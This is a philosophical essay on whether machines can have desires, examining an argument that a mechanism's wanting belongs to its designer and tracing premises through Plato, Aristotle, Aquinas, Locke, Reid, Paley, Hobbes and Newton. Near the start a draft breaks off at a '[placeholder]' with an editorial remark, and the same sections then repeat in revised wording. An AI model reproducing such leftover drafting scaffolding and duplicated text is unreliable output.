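# Whether mechanisms can have desires or goals, and whether a conscious designer must start their motion

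## The argument and the devices that test it

A mechanism is a system whose behaviour follows from the arrangement of its parts and the forces between them. Clocks, pumps and thermostats are mechanisms, and many biologists think living bodies are too. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mechanism could want anything, or whether saying that a machine "wants" something is only a loose way of talking about its builder.

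One old argument gives the wanting to the builder. It has four premises:

1. A mechanism only passes on force it has received.
2. A chain of things that only pass on motion needs a source outside the chain.
3. Only a conscious agent can be that source.
4. To want something is to originate motion towards it.

Conclusion: where a machine seems to want something, the wanting is its designer's.

Much of the material is in John Locke. In *Of Power*, he observed that a billiard ball that strikes another passes on motion it had received, and that we get our idea of beginning a motion only from willing our own limbs to move. In *Machine and Organism*, the French philosopher of biology Georges Canguilhem came close to the wording of premise 1 when he said that mechanical parts propagate movement without creating it, so a machine needs energy from outside.

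Premises 1 and 4 are enough to imply that the machine wants nothing, since if wanting means originating motion and mechanisms never originate motion, then no mechanism wants anything. Premises 2 and 3 serve to identify who or what does the wanting. So anyone who thinks a machine could have desires has to reject premise 1 or premise 4. Showing that something unconscious can start a chain of motion would refute premise 3, but the argument that the machine has no desires would still stand.

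The premises show at most that some conscious agent started the chain of motion, and that agent need not be the designer. When a child winds up a toy car, the child supplies the push, and the engineer who designed the gears may have died before the child was born. Reaching the engineer requires assuming that whoever arranged the parts also counts as having started them, which none of the four premises supports. The argument also runs into trouble if human bodies are mechanisms in the same sense, because premises 1 and 4 would then imply that the engineer has no desires either, leaving no one to attribute the desires to.

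### Force, energy, goals and desires

A force is a push or a pull, which changes how fast a body moves or in what direction. Energy is the capacity to do work, and work is force multiplied by the distance through which it acts. The total amount of energy is fixed, but a machine can deliver more force than it receives. Suppose one arm of a lever is five times as long as the other, and someone pushes the long end down one metre with a force of 100 newtons, doing 100 joules of work. Ignoring friction, the short end pushes up with 500 newtons through 20 centimetres, which is also 100 joules. The lever has delivered five times the force it received, so premise 1, read literally, is false of one of the simplest machines. It is more sensible to read the premise as claiming that a mechanism delivers no more energy than it has received.

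That leaves open when the energy arrived. A lever is a transmitter, meaning that all its output energy comes from the input acting on it at that moment. Soldiers wind up a catapult, perhaps minutes before firing it, and a light pull on the catch releases the stored energy. The catch is a trigger, meaning that a small input to it releases or directs energy already stored or supplied elsewhere. Canguilhem thought that the delay between storing energy and releasing it lets people forget that such machines depend on a living body. He may be right about the psychology, but that doesn't settle whether the dependence matters once the energy is stored. Premise 1 is also much less interesting if "received" can mean "received at some time or other", because everything that moves has received energy at some time.

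A device's energy also only partly explains its motion. In *What is Science?* (1969), a talk to science teachers, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised a schoolbook that showed a wind-up toy dog, asked what makes it move, and answered "energy". He pointed out that one could equally well say that energy makes it stop. He preferred the answer an ordinary person would give, that somebody wound the spring and it pushes the gears round as it unwinds. A device's energy limits how much it can do, but one has to open the toy to find out why it runs forwards instead of spinning on the spot.

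A goal, or end, is a state that some behaviour is for. Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances, which an observer can test by changing the starting point or adding an obstacle. Desire, or wanting, is a state of a subject that moves it to bring something about. People disagree about what else it involves. Locke called it an uneasiness of the mind for want of some absent good, which seems to require a mind that can be uneasy. He also said that a man may prefer flying to walking, though nobody would say he wills it. If such a preference is a desire, then some desires originate no motion, and premise 4 is at least too simple as a definition.

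### Push, direction and purpose

The argument combines three questions that are easier to answer separately: who or what starts the motion, what directs it, and whose purpose it serves. On a merchant sailing ship, the wind, which isn't a conscious agent, supplies the push, the helmsman steers, and the voyage serves the owner of the cargo. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

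Directing something still requires physical action. The physiologist Claude Bernard denied that a life force could produce anything, but he let it direct events. Canguilhem objected that directing without acting came close to magic. This objection doesn't apply to the helmsman, because his rudder pushes on the water. It does so with far less energy than the wind puts into the sails, so it works as a trigger in the sense above.

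Premises 1 to 3 all concern the first question, where the push comes from. Someone could refute all three and still face a second argument, about whose purpose the motion serves. In this version, the designer supplies the purpose, and the source of the push doesn't matter. A watch tells the time because people wanted to know the time, whether a spring or a battery drives it. We can call the first argument the motion version and the second the purpose version.

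The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, gave one of the clearer statements of the purpose version. He credited watches and motor-cars with "external teleology", meaning that their main function is to do something of interest to their makers or other people. Keeping themselves going, or producing more machines like themselves, is at most secondary. Broad saw no conflict between having a purpose and being a mechanism, since a watch is as purposeful as anything could be and its behaviour still follows entirely from how its parts fit together and the ordinary laws they obey. He thought the difficulty was explaining where such an arrangement came from. Machines make other machines, but anyone who follows the series back far enough arrives at a human body, a mind that animates it, and a design in that mind.

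Canguilhem made the same distinction between how a machine works and how it comes to be built. He held that cause and effect can explain how it works, but that nobody can understand its construction without considering people and their purposes. He thought this was also true of self-regulating machines. In his view, an automatic regulator is one machine that people have added to another, so the regulator's construction has to be explained in the same way.

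In a more recent form of the argument, the philosopher of biology Nicholson (2013) argues in *Organisms* that a machine serves the interests of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. He uses an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant itself. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner run for the benefit of its owner. On this view, a machine has only derived goals, which come from the purposes of whoever made it or uses it. An original goal would not depend on another agent's purposes.

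The purpose version seems to me [placeholder]

That draft broke off at a stray placeholder, so here is the complete section, which replaces it.

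## The argument and the devices that test it

A mechanism is a system whose behaviour follows from the arrangement of its parts and the forces between them. Clocks, pumps and thermostats are mechanisms, and many biologists think living bodies are too. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mechanism could want anything, or whether saying that a machine "wants" something is only a loose way of saying what its builder wants.

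One old argument gives the wanting to the builder. It has four premises:

1. A mechanism only passes on force it has received.
2. A chain of things that only pass on motion needs a source outside the chain.
3. Only a conscious agent can be that source.
4. To want something is to originate motion towards it.

Conclusion: where a machine seems to want something, the wanting is its designer's.

Much of the argument's material appears in John Locke. In *Of Power*, he observed that a billiard ball striking another transfers motion it had received, and that we get our idea of beginning a motion only from willing our own limbs to move. In *Machine and Organism*, the French philosopher of biology Georges Canguilhem came close to the wording of premise 1, writing that mechanical parts propagate movement without creating it, so a machine needs energy from outside.

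Premises 1 and 4 are enough by themselves to deny that the machine wants anything, because if wanting means originating motion and a mechanism never originates any, no mechanism wants. Anyone who thinks that a machine could have desires therefore has to reject premise 1 or premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 serve to identify what does the wanting instead. Showing that something unconscious can start a chain of motion would refute premise 3, but it would still follow from premises 1 and 4 that the machine wants nothing.

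The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because they show at most that some conscious agent started the chain of motion, and that agent need not be the designer. A child who winds up a toy car starts its motion, and the engineer who designed the gears may have died before the child was born. Crediting the engineer requires assuming that whoever arranged the parts also started them moving, which none of the four premises supports. The argument also requires that premise 1 not apply to people. If human bodies are mechanisms in the same sense, then by premises 1 and 4 the engineer has no desires either, and the desire can't be attributed to anyone.

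### Force, energy, goals and desires

A force is a push or a pull, which changes how fast a body moves or in what direction. Energy is the capacity to do work, and work is force multiplied by the distance through which it acts. Unlike force, energy is conserved. Suppose one arm of a lever is five times as long as the other, and someone pushes the long end down one metre with a force of 100 newtons, doing 100 joules of work. Ignoring friction, the short end pushes up with 500 newtons through 20 centimetres, which is also 100 joules. The lever has delivered five times the force it received, so premise 1, read literally, is false even of one of the simplest machines. It is more sensible to read the premise as the claim that a mechanism delivers no more energy than it has received.

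That leaves open when the energy arrived. A lever is a transmitter, meaning that all its output energy comes from the input acting on it at that moment. A catapult, by contrast, stores energy when soldiers wind it up, perhaps minutes before a light pull on the catch releases it. The catch is a trigger, meaning that a small input to it releases or directs energy already stored or supplied elsewhere. Canguilhem thought that the delay between storing energy and releasing it lets people forget that such machines depend on a living body. He may be right about the psychology, but premise 1 is much less interesting if "received" can mean "received at some time or other", because that is true of people as well as catapults.

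Knowing that a device has energy also explains little about why it moves as it does. In *What is Science?* (1969), a talk to science teachers, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised a schoolbook for teaching that "energy" makes a wind-up toy dog move. He pointed out that one could equally well say that energy makes it stop. He preferred the everyday explanation that somebody wound the spring, which pushes the gears round as it unwinds. The amount of energy in a device limits how much it can do, but one has to open the toy to find out why it runs forwards and doesn't spin on the spot.

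A goal, or end, is a state that some behaviour is for. Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. An observer can check this from outside by moving the starting point or adding an obstacle. Desire, or wanting, is a state of a subject that moves it to bring something about. There is disagreement about what else desire involves. Locke called it an uneasiness of the mind for want of some absent good, which seems to require a mind that can be uneasy. He also remarked that a man may prefer flying to walking, though nobody would say that he wills it. If such a preference is a desire, some desires originate no motion, and premise 4 is at least too simple as a definition.

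### Push, direction and purpose

The argument combines three questions that are easier to consider separately: who or what starts the motion, what directs it, and whose purpose it serves. Answering one doesn't answer the others. On a merchant sailing ship, for example, the wind, which isn't conscious, moves the ship, the helmsman steers it, and the voyage serves the owner of the cargo.

Directing still requires physical action. Canguilhem complained that the physiologist Claude Bernard, who denied that a life force could produce anything, still let it direct events. He thought that directing without acting came close to magic. The complaint doesn't apply to the helmsman, because his rudder pushes on the water. It does so with far less energy than the wind puts into the sails, so it works as a trigger in the sense above.

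Premises 1 to 3 belong to the motion version of the argument, which is about where a mechanism's motion comes from. Someone could refute all three and still have to answer the purpose version, in which the designer supplies the mechanism's purpose and the source of its motion doesn't matter. A watch tells the time because people wanted to know the time, whether a spring or a battery drives it.

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) gave one of the clearer statements of the purpose version. He said watches and motor-cars have "external teleology", meaning that their main function is to do something of interest to their makers or other people. Keeping themselves going or producing more machines like themselves is at most secondary. Broad saw no conflict between having a purpose and being a mechanism. In his view, a watch is as purposeful as anything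 could be, yet its behaviour follows entirely from how its parts fit together and the ordinary laws they obey. He thought the difficulty starts when one asks where such an arrangement came from. Machines make other machines, but he held that the series eventually leads back to a human body, a mind that animates it, and a design in that mind.

Canguilhem similarly distinguished how a machine runs from how it came to be built. Cause and effect can explain its operation, he argued, but we can't understand its construction without referring to people and their purposes. He thought this was also true of self-regulating machines, because an automatic regulator is itself a machine that people have added to another, and its construction has to be explained in the same way.

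A more recent form of the argument comes from the philosopher of biology Nicholson (2013), who argues in *Organisms* that a machine serves the interests of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. In an example he borrows, an elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant itself. An air conditioner's pump circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner run, and this benefits its owner. On this view a machine has only derived goals, meaning that it has them because someone else made it or uses it for those ends. An original goal would not depend on another agent's purposes.

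The purpose version is harder to refute than the motion version, because no discovery about springs or batteries bears on it. But it concerns only goals. To extend it to desires, a defender has to add that a thing can want something only if it has an original goal, and that claim needs its own argument.

### Five devices

A lever is a rigid bar on a pivot, so pushing one end down raises the other. The load stops rising when the person stops pushing, which makes the lever the device that best fits the argument.

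In a wind-up toy car, a key tightens a coiled spring, a ratchet keeps the spring from slipping back, and the spring turns the gears and wheels as it unwinds. The car keeps moving after the child lets go. Feynman described how his father would have traced the motion further back, saying that the child could wind the spring because she had eaten, and that her food grew because the sun was shining. Anyone who holds premise 3 has to explain why the chain of causes should stop at the child, who is conscious, when it continues back to the sun.

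A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial, and switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Engineers call this negative feedback. The heat comes from the electricity supply. Turning the dial takes a fraction of a joule, while a two-kilowatt heater gives out 2,000 joules every second.

The cart that steers towards light comes from Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroanatomist who in 1984 described a series of imaginary vehicles with very simple wiring. This one has two light sensors in front and a motor for each back wheel, and the wires cross, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor gets more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings towards the lamp. If the wires are uncrossed, it turns away. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) plots the two paths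 side by side. Braitenberg expected people to describe such carts in psychological language, and he reminded them that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves" (quoted in Swarthmore College's *Cogs1 Spring 2007*, 2007). This is true of the sensors and the wires, but less obviously true of the cart's route across a particular floor, which depends on where somebody has left the lamp.

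A classic chess program lists the legal moves, works through the possible replies several moves ahead, gives each resulting position a numerical score, and picks the move that scores best against the opponent's strongest play. The programmer wrote the scoring rule but may well still lose to the program.

The two versions give these answers:

| Device | Source of its energy | Whose wanting, on the motion version | Whose end, on the purpose version |
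|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | The person pushing, at that moment | The person pushing | The person using it to lift |
| Wind-up car | A spring that a child wound earlier | The child | The toymaker or the child |
| Heater with thermostat | The electricity supply | Unclear | The householder |
| Light-seeking cart | A battery | Whoever charged it, perhaps | The builder |
| Chess program | The electricity supply | Unclear | The programmer or the user |

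Neither version allows for degrees of desire. Both imply that a device wants nothing, however flexible it is, so the chess program no more wants to win than the lever wants to lift. Many people will find this easy to accept for the heater and harder for the chess program, but that difficulty by itself is not a reason to think it false.

The heater is a problem for the motion version of the argument. The staff of the power station supply its energy, and they have never heard of the room. Switching the heater on only releases that energy, and the thermostat does the same several times an hour with nobody at home. If a defender says that the householder originates the heating by switching it on, then the thermostat originates it too. To tell the two cases apart, the defender has to say that the householder is conscious, or that the warmth is her goal and not the thermostat's, and neither answer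 is about where the motion comes from.

A programmer who plays chess against her own program is an awkward case for the purpose version. She wants to win, but the program's moves tend towards her defeat. A defender can fairly answer that she wanted a strong opponent, and the program serves that end by playing well. But giving her a good game is a different end from checkmating her, and the moves are organised around checkmating her, which she doesn't want while she is playing.

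## Why motion was thought to need a conscious source

For more than two thousand years, from Plato to William Paley, philosophers defended versions of premises 2 and 3, which trace a chain of motion back to a conscious source. Most were arguing for the existence of God or gods, and they thought about stars and human bodies more often than machines. Their arguments are therefore so general that, if they work, they apply to the engineer's arm as well as to anything the engineer builds.

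### Plato's self-moving soul

In the tenth book of Plato's *Laws*, an unnamed Athenian argues against people who don't believe in gods. He counts ten kinds of motion, and his argument depends on the last two. The ninth moves other things but needs something else to move it, while the tenth moves itself as well as other things.

He gives two reasons for thinking that the tenth kind comes first. When one thing changes a second, which changes a third, only something that moves itself could have started the series, because anything else would have needed a push. He then asks his companions to suppose that everything came together and stood still. Nothing would be left to push anything else, so motion could only start again in something that moves itself.

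The first reason shows that if a series has a beginning, nothing else can have moved its first member, but it gives no reason to think that every series has a beginning. The second assumes that the world could stand still and then start moving again. If things have always been moving, nothing had to start them.

The Athenian next asks what to call a thing that moves itself, and his companion Clinias answers that it is alive. They agree that things with souls are alive too. The Athenian then defines soul as the motion that can move itself. The definition doesn't follow, since self-moving things and things with souls could both be alive without being the same things. If we accept it anyway, "soul" means only self-motion, which leaves open whether everything that moves itself also thinks or wants.

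The Athenian in Plato's *Laws* assumes that the source of motion is conscious. He says that soul drives everything by its own motions, which include wish, reflection, forethought, joy, fear, hate and love. (Benjamin Jowett's translation, in *Excerpt, Book X, Laws*, has "will" instead of "wish".) He first brings consciousness into the argument with this list, and nothing earlier supports it.

He argues separately that the soul that turns the heavens must be wise and good, because reason is regular and orderly, and so is a globe that spins in one place. But a spinning top is also regular, and nobody concludes from this that a wise soul is turning it. He is also unsure how a soul would move the sun, and leaves three possibilities open: it might live inside the sun, as our souls live in us, push it from outside with a body made of fire or air, or guide it by some marvellous power without having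 a body.

### Aristotle's chain of movers

Aristotle agreed with Plato that chains of movers come to an end, but he argued for it differently. Book VII of his *Physics* opens with the claim that everything in motion is moved by something. This is plausible for a thrown stone. For things that seem to move themselves, he offers a proof. Any moving body has parts, and if one part were at rest, the body would not be moving. And if a thing comes to rest because something else does, he says, something must have been moving it.

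The proof treats a necessary condition of motion as a cause of it. A train can't move as a whole unless its rear carriage moves, but the rear carriage doesn't pull the train.

In Book VIII, Aristotle considers fire, which rises, and stones, which fall, with nothing visibly pushing either. He denies that they move themselves. An animal that can make itself walk can also make itself stop, but fire can't make itself go down. He says the stone's mover is either whatever made it heavy or whatever removed an obstacle to its fall. He calls someone who pulls away a pillar from under a roof only the "accidental cause" of the roof's motion, so he already distinguished releasing a motion from being its real source.

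Later physicists rejected the general claim because, by the principle of inertia, a moving body that nothing acts on keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line. But many moving things do need something to keep them going, such as a stone pushed across rough ground. In Aristotle's example, a man's hand moves a stick, which moves a stone. He says the man is more properly the stone's mover than the stick is, since the stick can't move anything without the man, and he could move the stone without it.

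Why couldn't such a chain go back forever? Book VII gives an argument in terms of time:

1. Suppose that B moves A, C moves B, D moves C, and so on without end.
2. A mover moves the next thing only while it is itself in motion, so all of them move at the same time.
3. A finishes its motion in a finite time.
4. In that time infinitely many things have moved, so there has been an infinite motion in a finite time, which is impossible.

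Aristotle himself noticed the gap in step 4. Infinitely many things could each make a small movement at once without contradiction. He tried to close the gap by adding that a mover must touch what it moves. All the members would then form a single thing, and he held that a single thing can't complete an infinite motion in a finite time.

Joining the moving things together doesn't help the argument, because none of them has to move any further. If an infinitely long train rolls forward one metre in one second, the distances its carriages cover add up to an infinite total, but each carriage moves only one metre.

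### Aristotle on animals that seem to start moving

The *Physics* is also hard to use in support of the view that motion must have begun with a conscious act, because Aristotle thought that motion never began. A first motion would need something able to cause motion and something able to undergo it, in the right condition and close enough together. If they had not been moving before, something must have changed to bring this about, and that change would have been an earlier motion. So Aristotle's first mover isn't the earliest one. It is first because the other movers depend on it while they are moving, as a stick depends on the man moving it.

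He considers an objection based on animals. An animal lies still and then gets up and walks, although nothing outside seems to have pushed it. If an animal can begin motion out of complete rest, perhaps the universe did too.

Aristotle replies that the description of the animal is false, because some part of its body is always moving, and its surroundings may cause that motion. Such motions can affect its thought or appetite, which then sets the whole animal moving. Later in Book VIII he says, for example, that animals sleep while digesting food, then wake up and move when the nourishment has spread through the body, so their movement starts with something that came from outside. Feynman reasoned in much the same way when he traced the winding of a toy back to the child's meal.

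Aristotle says that the man with the stick moves the stone without anything else moving him, but also that animals do not strictly originate their own movement. He partly reconciles these claims by dividing the self-mover into parts. He argues that nothing can move itself as a whole, because it would have to give and receive the same motion at once, like a teacher learning the lesson he is teaching. One part must therefore cause the motion without being in motion, and another part must be moved.

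### Whether an unmoved mover has to be conscious

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that the unmoved source of an animal's movement is a good the animal can achieve by acting, rather than its conscious will. He distinguishes what starts a movement from the means by which it does so and from the thing that moves. He then divides what starts the movement into this good and appetite, which includes wishes and bodily desires. Appetite moves the animal, but the good must first move the appetite.

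Suppose a thirsty man sees a jug of water across the room. In Aristotle's account, the water arouses his appetite, and his appetite moves his joints and muscles so that he walks over. Aristotle adds that thought never produces movement without some appetite. Desire is therefore a middle link in the chain. The water starts the chain without itself being moved, and it isn't conscious.

Aristotle makes the same contrast in *On the Motion of Animals*, where the prime mover moves things without itself moving, while desire moves things only by being moved itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), the work is about how the soul moves the body, which Aristotle had called a very difficult problem in the *Physics*. His answer conflicts with premise 4. If he is right, wanting something doesn't originate motion, because the object of the desire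 has already acted on the one who wants it.

Aristotle agrees that the water moves an animal only if the animal perceives or imagines it. A defender of the old argument can cite this need for awareness, but the awareness is in the animal, which isn't the unmoved member of the chain.

It is also doubtful that the object always starts the motion, because Aristotle allows that a seeming good can take the place of a real one. If the jug is empty but the man thinks there is water in it, he still gets up. His belief must be what moves him. That belief has causes of its own, such as having watched someone fill the jug that morning, so nothing in this version of the story is an unmoved starting point.

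The *Physics* argues that the motion of the whole world depends on a first mover that is eternal and unmoved. Aristotle thinks it better to assume one such mover than many, partly because we should prefer fewer causes when the results are the same. None of these steps is about thinking. He does praise the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras for saying that nothing affects Mind, but his reason is that Anaxagoras had made Mind the source of motion, and such a source must be unmoved. It doesn't follow that whatever is unmoved must be a mind. Aristotle's own example of movement that starts from a point at rest is a joint, where the socket stays still while the bone turns in it, and a socket isn't conscious. He argues elsewhere that the first mover thinks, but he relies there on further premises about what kind of activity would be worthy of it.

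### Aquinas and two kinds of series

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas turned Aristotle's reasoning into the first of his five arguments for the existence of God, known as the first way (reprinted in the course book *Unit 2*). For Aquinas, to move something is to bring it from potentially being in some state to actually being in it, as fire makes cold wood hot. Nothing can be both potentially and actually hot at the same time, so nothing can move itself, and whatever is in motion needs something else to move it. That mover may need another, but the series can't go on forever, because later movers move only when the first mover moves them, "as the staff moves only because it is put in motion by the hand". He concludes that there is a first mover, and that everyone understands this to be God.

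As it stands, the step about the series assumes what it is supposed to prove. Saying that later members move only because of the first one assumes that there is a first one, but in an endless series every member has another to move it.

He is better read as arguing that the first member of the series matters because it has power of its own, more than because it comes first. The staff can push only with power it gets from the hand. If every member gets its power from another, it is hard to see where the power comes from, and adding more members doesn't help. Similarly, no number of goods wagons will haul each other up a hill without an engine.

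Aquinas knew that this reasoning doesn't cover every series of causes. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he contrasts a stick moving a stone with the father of Socrates. The stick moves the stone only while a hand moves the stick, but a man's being somebody's son plays no part in his begetting a son, and his own father may be long dead. Aquinas thought that the first kind of series must have a first member, but he saw nothing impossible in an endless line of fathers and sons. He was answering people who claimed to prove that the world had a beginning, so he was careful not to rest his case for God on a first event in time.

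The distinction is useful for thinking about machines. A lever is like the stick. The child who winds a toy car is more like the father, and the engineer who designed the car is further back still. Someone who accepts everything Aquinas says about hands and sticks still has no reason to put the engineer at the head of the series moving the car now.

The spring moves the gears, and the gears move the wheels. If the series starts with the spring, its first member isn't conscious, and premise 3 is false for this series. Aquinas would probably deny that it starts there. An unwinding spring is also changing from one state to another, so by his principle something else must be moving it, and the series must eventually lead back to God.

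But then the same holds for the engineer's arm, and for his will if willing involves any change. Combined with premise 4, the first way would imply that only God wants anything, so it gives no reason to say that the engineer wants and the machine doesn't.

In the first of his five ways, Aquinas doesn't argue that the first mover is conscious. He says only that people take it to be God. His case for an intelligence behind nature comes partly from the fifth way, which is about purposes, not the source of motion.

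### Locke on where the idea comes from

Locke's remarks about billiard balls and willing come from a chapter on how people get the idea of power. A blow that sets a ball rolling may also dent it. Being dented isn't something the ball does, and Locke thought that rolling on after the blow was little more of an action, so he considered the struck ball passive.

In Book II, chapter 21, section 2 of his *Essay*, Locke says he is asking how we get the idea of power, not where power comes from, so his account should not be read as a proof that only minds can begin a motion. He thinks it worth considering whether matter has no active power, God has only active power, and created spirits have both active and passive power, but he does not pursue the question. Getting from his claim about ideas to premise 3 requires assuming that a thing exists only where we first got the idea of it. But the sun would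 be hot even if we had got our idea of heat only from fires.

The claim about ideas is also open to doubt. Isaac Watts, in *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*, thought that children probably get the idea of active power much more from sensing bodies move other bodies than from reflection. Developmental evidence could in principle settle this, but either result would concern children's concepts, not what can start a motion.

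Locke's appeal to experience has another limit. When he raises his hand, he knows that he willed it and that the hand went up, but he can't tell by introspection whether something else caused him to will it. People don't feel their nerves working either, so the feeling that an act of will comes from nowhere is poor evidence that it does.

### Reid and Paley on agents

Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), made a stronger claim than Locke had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he held that only beings with will and understanding are agents. Reid also held that agents are efficient causes of some of their actions, meaning that they produce those actions by exerting their own power. For Reid, having active power means being able to produce an action or refrain from it, with the choice up to the agent.

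This resembles Aristotle's point that fire could stop itself if it moved itself. It also explains why Reid thought understanding was necessary, since a being that chooses between acting and refraining needs some grasp of both options.

Reid saw that a person's will could itself be just another link in a chain of causes. *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* defines liberty as a power over the determinations of one's own will. If what a man wills always follows necessarily from something involuntary, he isn't free. So for Reid, a conscious decision before a movement doesn't make the person free if earlier causes made that decision necessary.

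That makes premise 3 much harder to defend. Anyone who relies on Reid has to show that human decisions are independent in this way. Pointing to consciousness isn't enough, because a person could be fully conscious of a decision that earlier events had made inevitable.

Independence from earlier causes isn't enough either. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when a radioactive atom will decay. If that is correct, the decay is a kind of beginning that involves no mind. Reid could fairly answer that the decay isn't up to the atom. But then the agent differs from the atom in having control over what happens, and premise 3 was supposed to be about where motion comes from.

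Reid's account doesn't support premise 4 either. Someone can want another drink and decide not to have one. If active power is the power to make that decision, then wanting the drink is different from exercising the power, and a being could have a desire without originating anything. So even if Reid were right that no machine is an agent, the machine might still have desires.

William Paley, an English clergyman, is best known for comparing living things to a watch. In *On The Teleological Argument*, an extract from his *Natural Theology* (1802), he imagines someone who explains a watch as the result of "the laws of metallic nature". Paley objects that a law can't cause anything. A law, he argues, is only the way an agent acts, so it does nothing without an agent and a power that are both distinct from it.

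Paley is right that a law doesn't push anything. The law describing how a steel spring behaves won't turn the hands of a watch that has no spring. The same could be argued of mechanism, since an arrangement of gears does nothing until a force acts on it. But in both cases the missing part is a spring or a weight. Paley calls it an agent, and a spring is an agent if the word means only something that acts. He needs another argument to show that the agent must be a person.

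In *Personality of the Deity*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that whatever can contrive and design must be a person. This is an argument from the design of the world, so it belongs to the purpose version.

### Hobbes's reply

More than a century before Reid, Thomas Hobbes rejected the idea that wanting lies outside the chain of causes. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), he describes life as a motion of limbs that begins in some principal part within. He asks why we shouldn't say that automata, such as watches that move by springs and wheels, have an artificial life. He compares the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. Plato's Clinias had said that a thing that moves itself is alive. Hobbes accepts something close to that and counts the watch as moving itself.

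In chapter 6, Hobbes explains desire as a kind of motion inside the body. Walking, speaking and other voluntary motions depend on a prior thought about where to go or what to do, so he calls the imagination their "first internal beginning". He then argues that visible movement starts with movements too small to see. A body that crosses a large space must first cross a small part of it, and this small motion can exist even if people can't see it. Hobbes calls these small beginnings of motion inside the body "endeavour". When an endeavour is directed towards something that causes it, he calls it appetite or desire.

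The thirsty man's desire, on this account, is a slight motion in his body towards the water. The sight of the water caused it, and if nothing interferes it grows into walking. It is the first of the events inside him that lead to the walk, but it has causes outside him. Aristotle had also put desire in the middle of the chain of causes. Hobbes goes further by making desire a bodily motion, so nothing in the chain has to differ in kind from the rest.

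Hobbes's argument from small distances makes it likely that visible movements begin with invisible ones, but it doesn't show that the invisible ones are desires. They might instead be effects of desire, which could be something else. His definition of desire also seems too broad. If a slight motion towards its cause is enough for desire, then a nail that starts to slide towards a magnet wants to reach it. Hobbes is describing motions within the human body, but he would need to explain how they differ from the nail's. Saying that they occur inside a person doesn't help much when the question is whether other things can have desires.

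Still, his account is a coherent alternative to premise 4. If a human desire can have causes and still be a desire, then being one link in a chain of causes doesn't rule out a machine's having desires. The defender of the old argument would have to find some other difference between the man and the machine.

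## Where the motion of machines and people comes from

After Hobbes, a defender of the old argument had to find a difference between a man and a machine. The obvious candidate is the argument's own premise that people start motions while machines only pass them on. Physics bears on the claim about machines, and physiologists have tested some implications of the claim about people.

### Inertia and the need for a mover

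Isaac Newton made the principle of inertia his first law of motion. A moving body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. This is easy to miss in everyday life because friction slows things down. A sledge stops soon after the horse does because the snow rubs against its runners, and on smooth ice it slides further. Voyager 1, a space probe that NASA launched in 1977, is still moving away from the sun at about 17 kilometres a second, although no engine is driving it. So an object can keep moving without anything pushing it, and the first law doesn't rule out that it has always been moving.

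Many philosophers have concluded that inertia defeats Aquinas's argument from motion to a first mover, but Edward Feser, a philosopher who defends Aquinas, disagrees in a paper for the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics (2012). He points out that Newton's law describes what a coasting body does but not why, so there could be a further cause that isn't a force. He also thinks Aquinas and Newton meant different things by "motion", which for Aquinas included changes such as heating up and for Newton meant only change of place. Physicists treat steady motion as a state, like rest, and require a force only for a departure from it. If steady motion isn't a change, Aquinas's principle that whatever changes is changed by something else doesn't apply to it. If a body speeds up or turns, Newton and Aquinas agree that something must be making it do so. In *Local Motion and the Principle of Inertia*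 (2004), the philosopher Thomas McLaughlin similarly argues that both traditions require something to begin a motion but not necessarily anything to sustain it.

It seems consistent to accept both Newton's law and Aquinas's principle. But premise 3 requires a conscious source, and Feser reaches one only by supposing that coasting is a real change after all. A coasting baseball could keep reaching new places forever, and he doubts that a finite cause, such as a thrower who may since have died, could produce endless motion. He concludes that the cause would have to be an everlasting intelligence, like those that medieval philosophers thought moved the heavens, or God himself.

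Michael Rota, replying in the same volume, imagines a baseball coasting through a finite universe bounded by a brick wall light years away. The ball's motion will end at the wall, so the thrower seems to be a sufficient cause. If God then removed the wall, it would be odd for the ball to suddenly need a new mover. Feser answers that the ball could always have moved forever and the wall only blocked it, so it needed the extra mover from the start. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a ball that hits a fence after ten metres also needs a supernatural mover.

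Even if his argument works, it shows only that the cause lasts for ever, not that it thinks. Like Aquinas's first way, the argument applies to people as much as to machines.

### Starting from rest

Two lead balls at rest in otherwise empty space would start to move, because gravity pulls each towards the other. Neither ball moves itself, since each moves only because of the other, and neither has to be moving already in order to pull. The Athenian in Plato's Laws missed this possibility when he argued that if everything stood still, only something that moves itself could start motion again. He considered only things that move themselves and things that need a push.

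While the balls are apart, they have potential energy, which depends on how things are arranged. As they fall toward each other, it turns into kinetic energy, the energy of motion. The total energy stays the same throughout, which is the principle of the conservation of energy. A coiled spring and a charged battery also hold energy while they sit still.

One can still ask how the balls came to be apart. An earlier motion might have separated them, and that motion came from an earlier store of energy, and so on. No particular step in such a series requires a mind.

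Conservation of energy also makes a source of motion harder to define. If a source has to create energy, nothing in ordinary physics qualifies. Many things qualify if a source only has to turn stored energy into motion, and most of them aren't conscious.

### Levers and relays

A mechanism can pass on energy or release it, and the amounts are very different. The lever described earlier passed on all 100 joules it received. If the person pushes half as far, the load rises half as far.

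A relay is a switch that an electromagnet closes. If the magnet's coil uses half a watt and the switch controls a 2,000-watt heater, the heater gives out 4,000 times as much energy as the coil uses in the same time. None of the coil's energy goes into the heater. Doubling the current in the coil doesn't make the heater hotter, because the switch is either open or closed.

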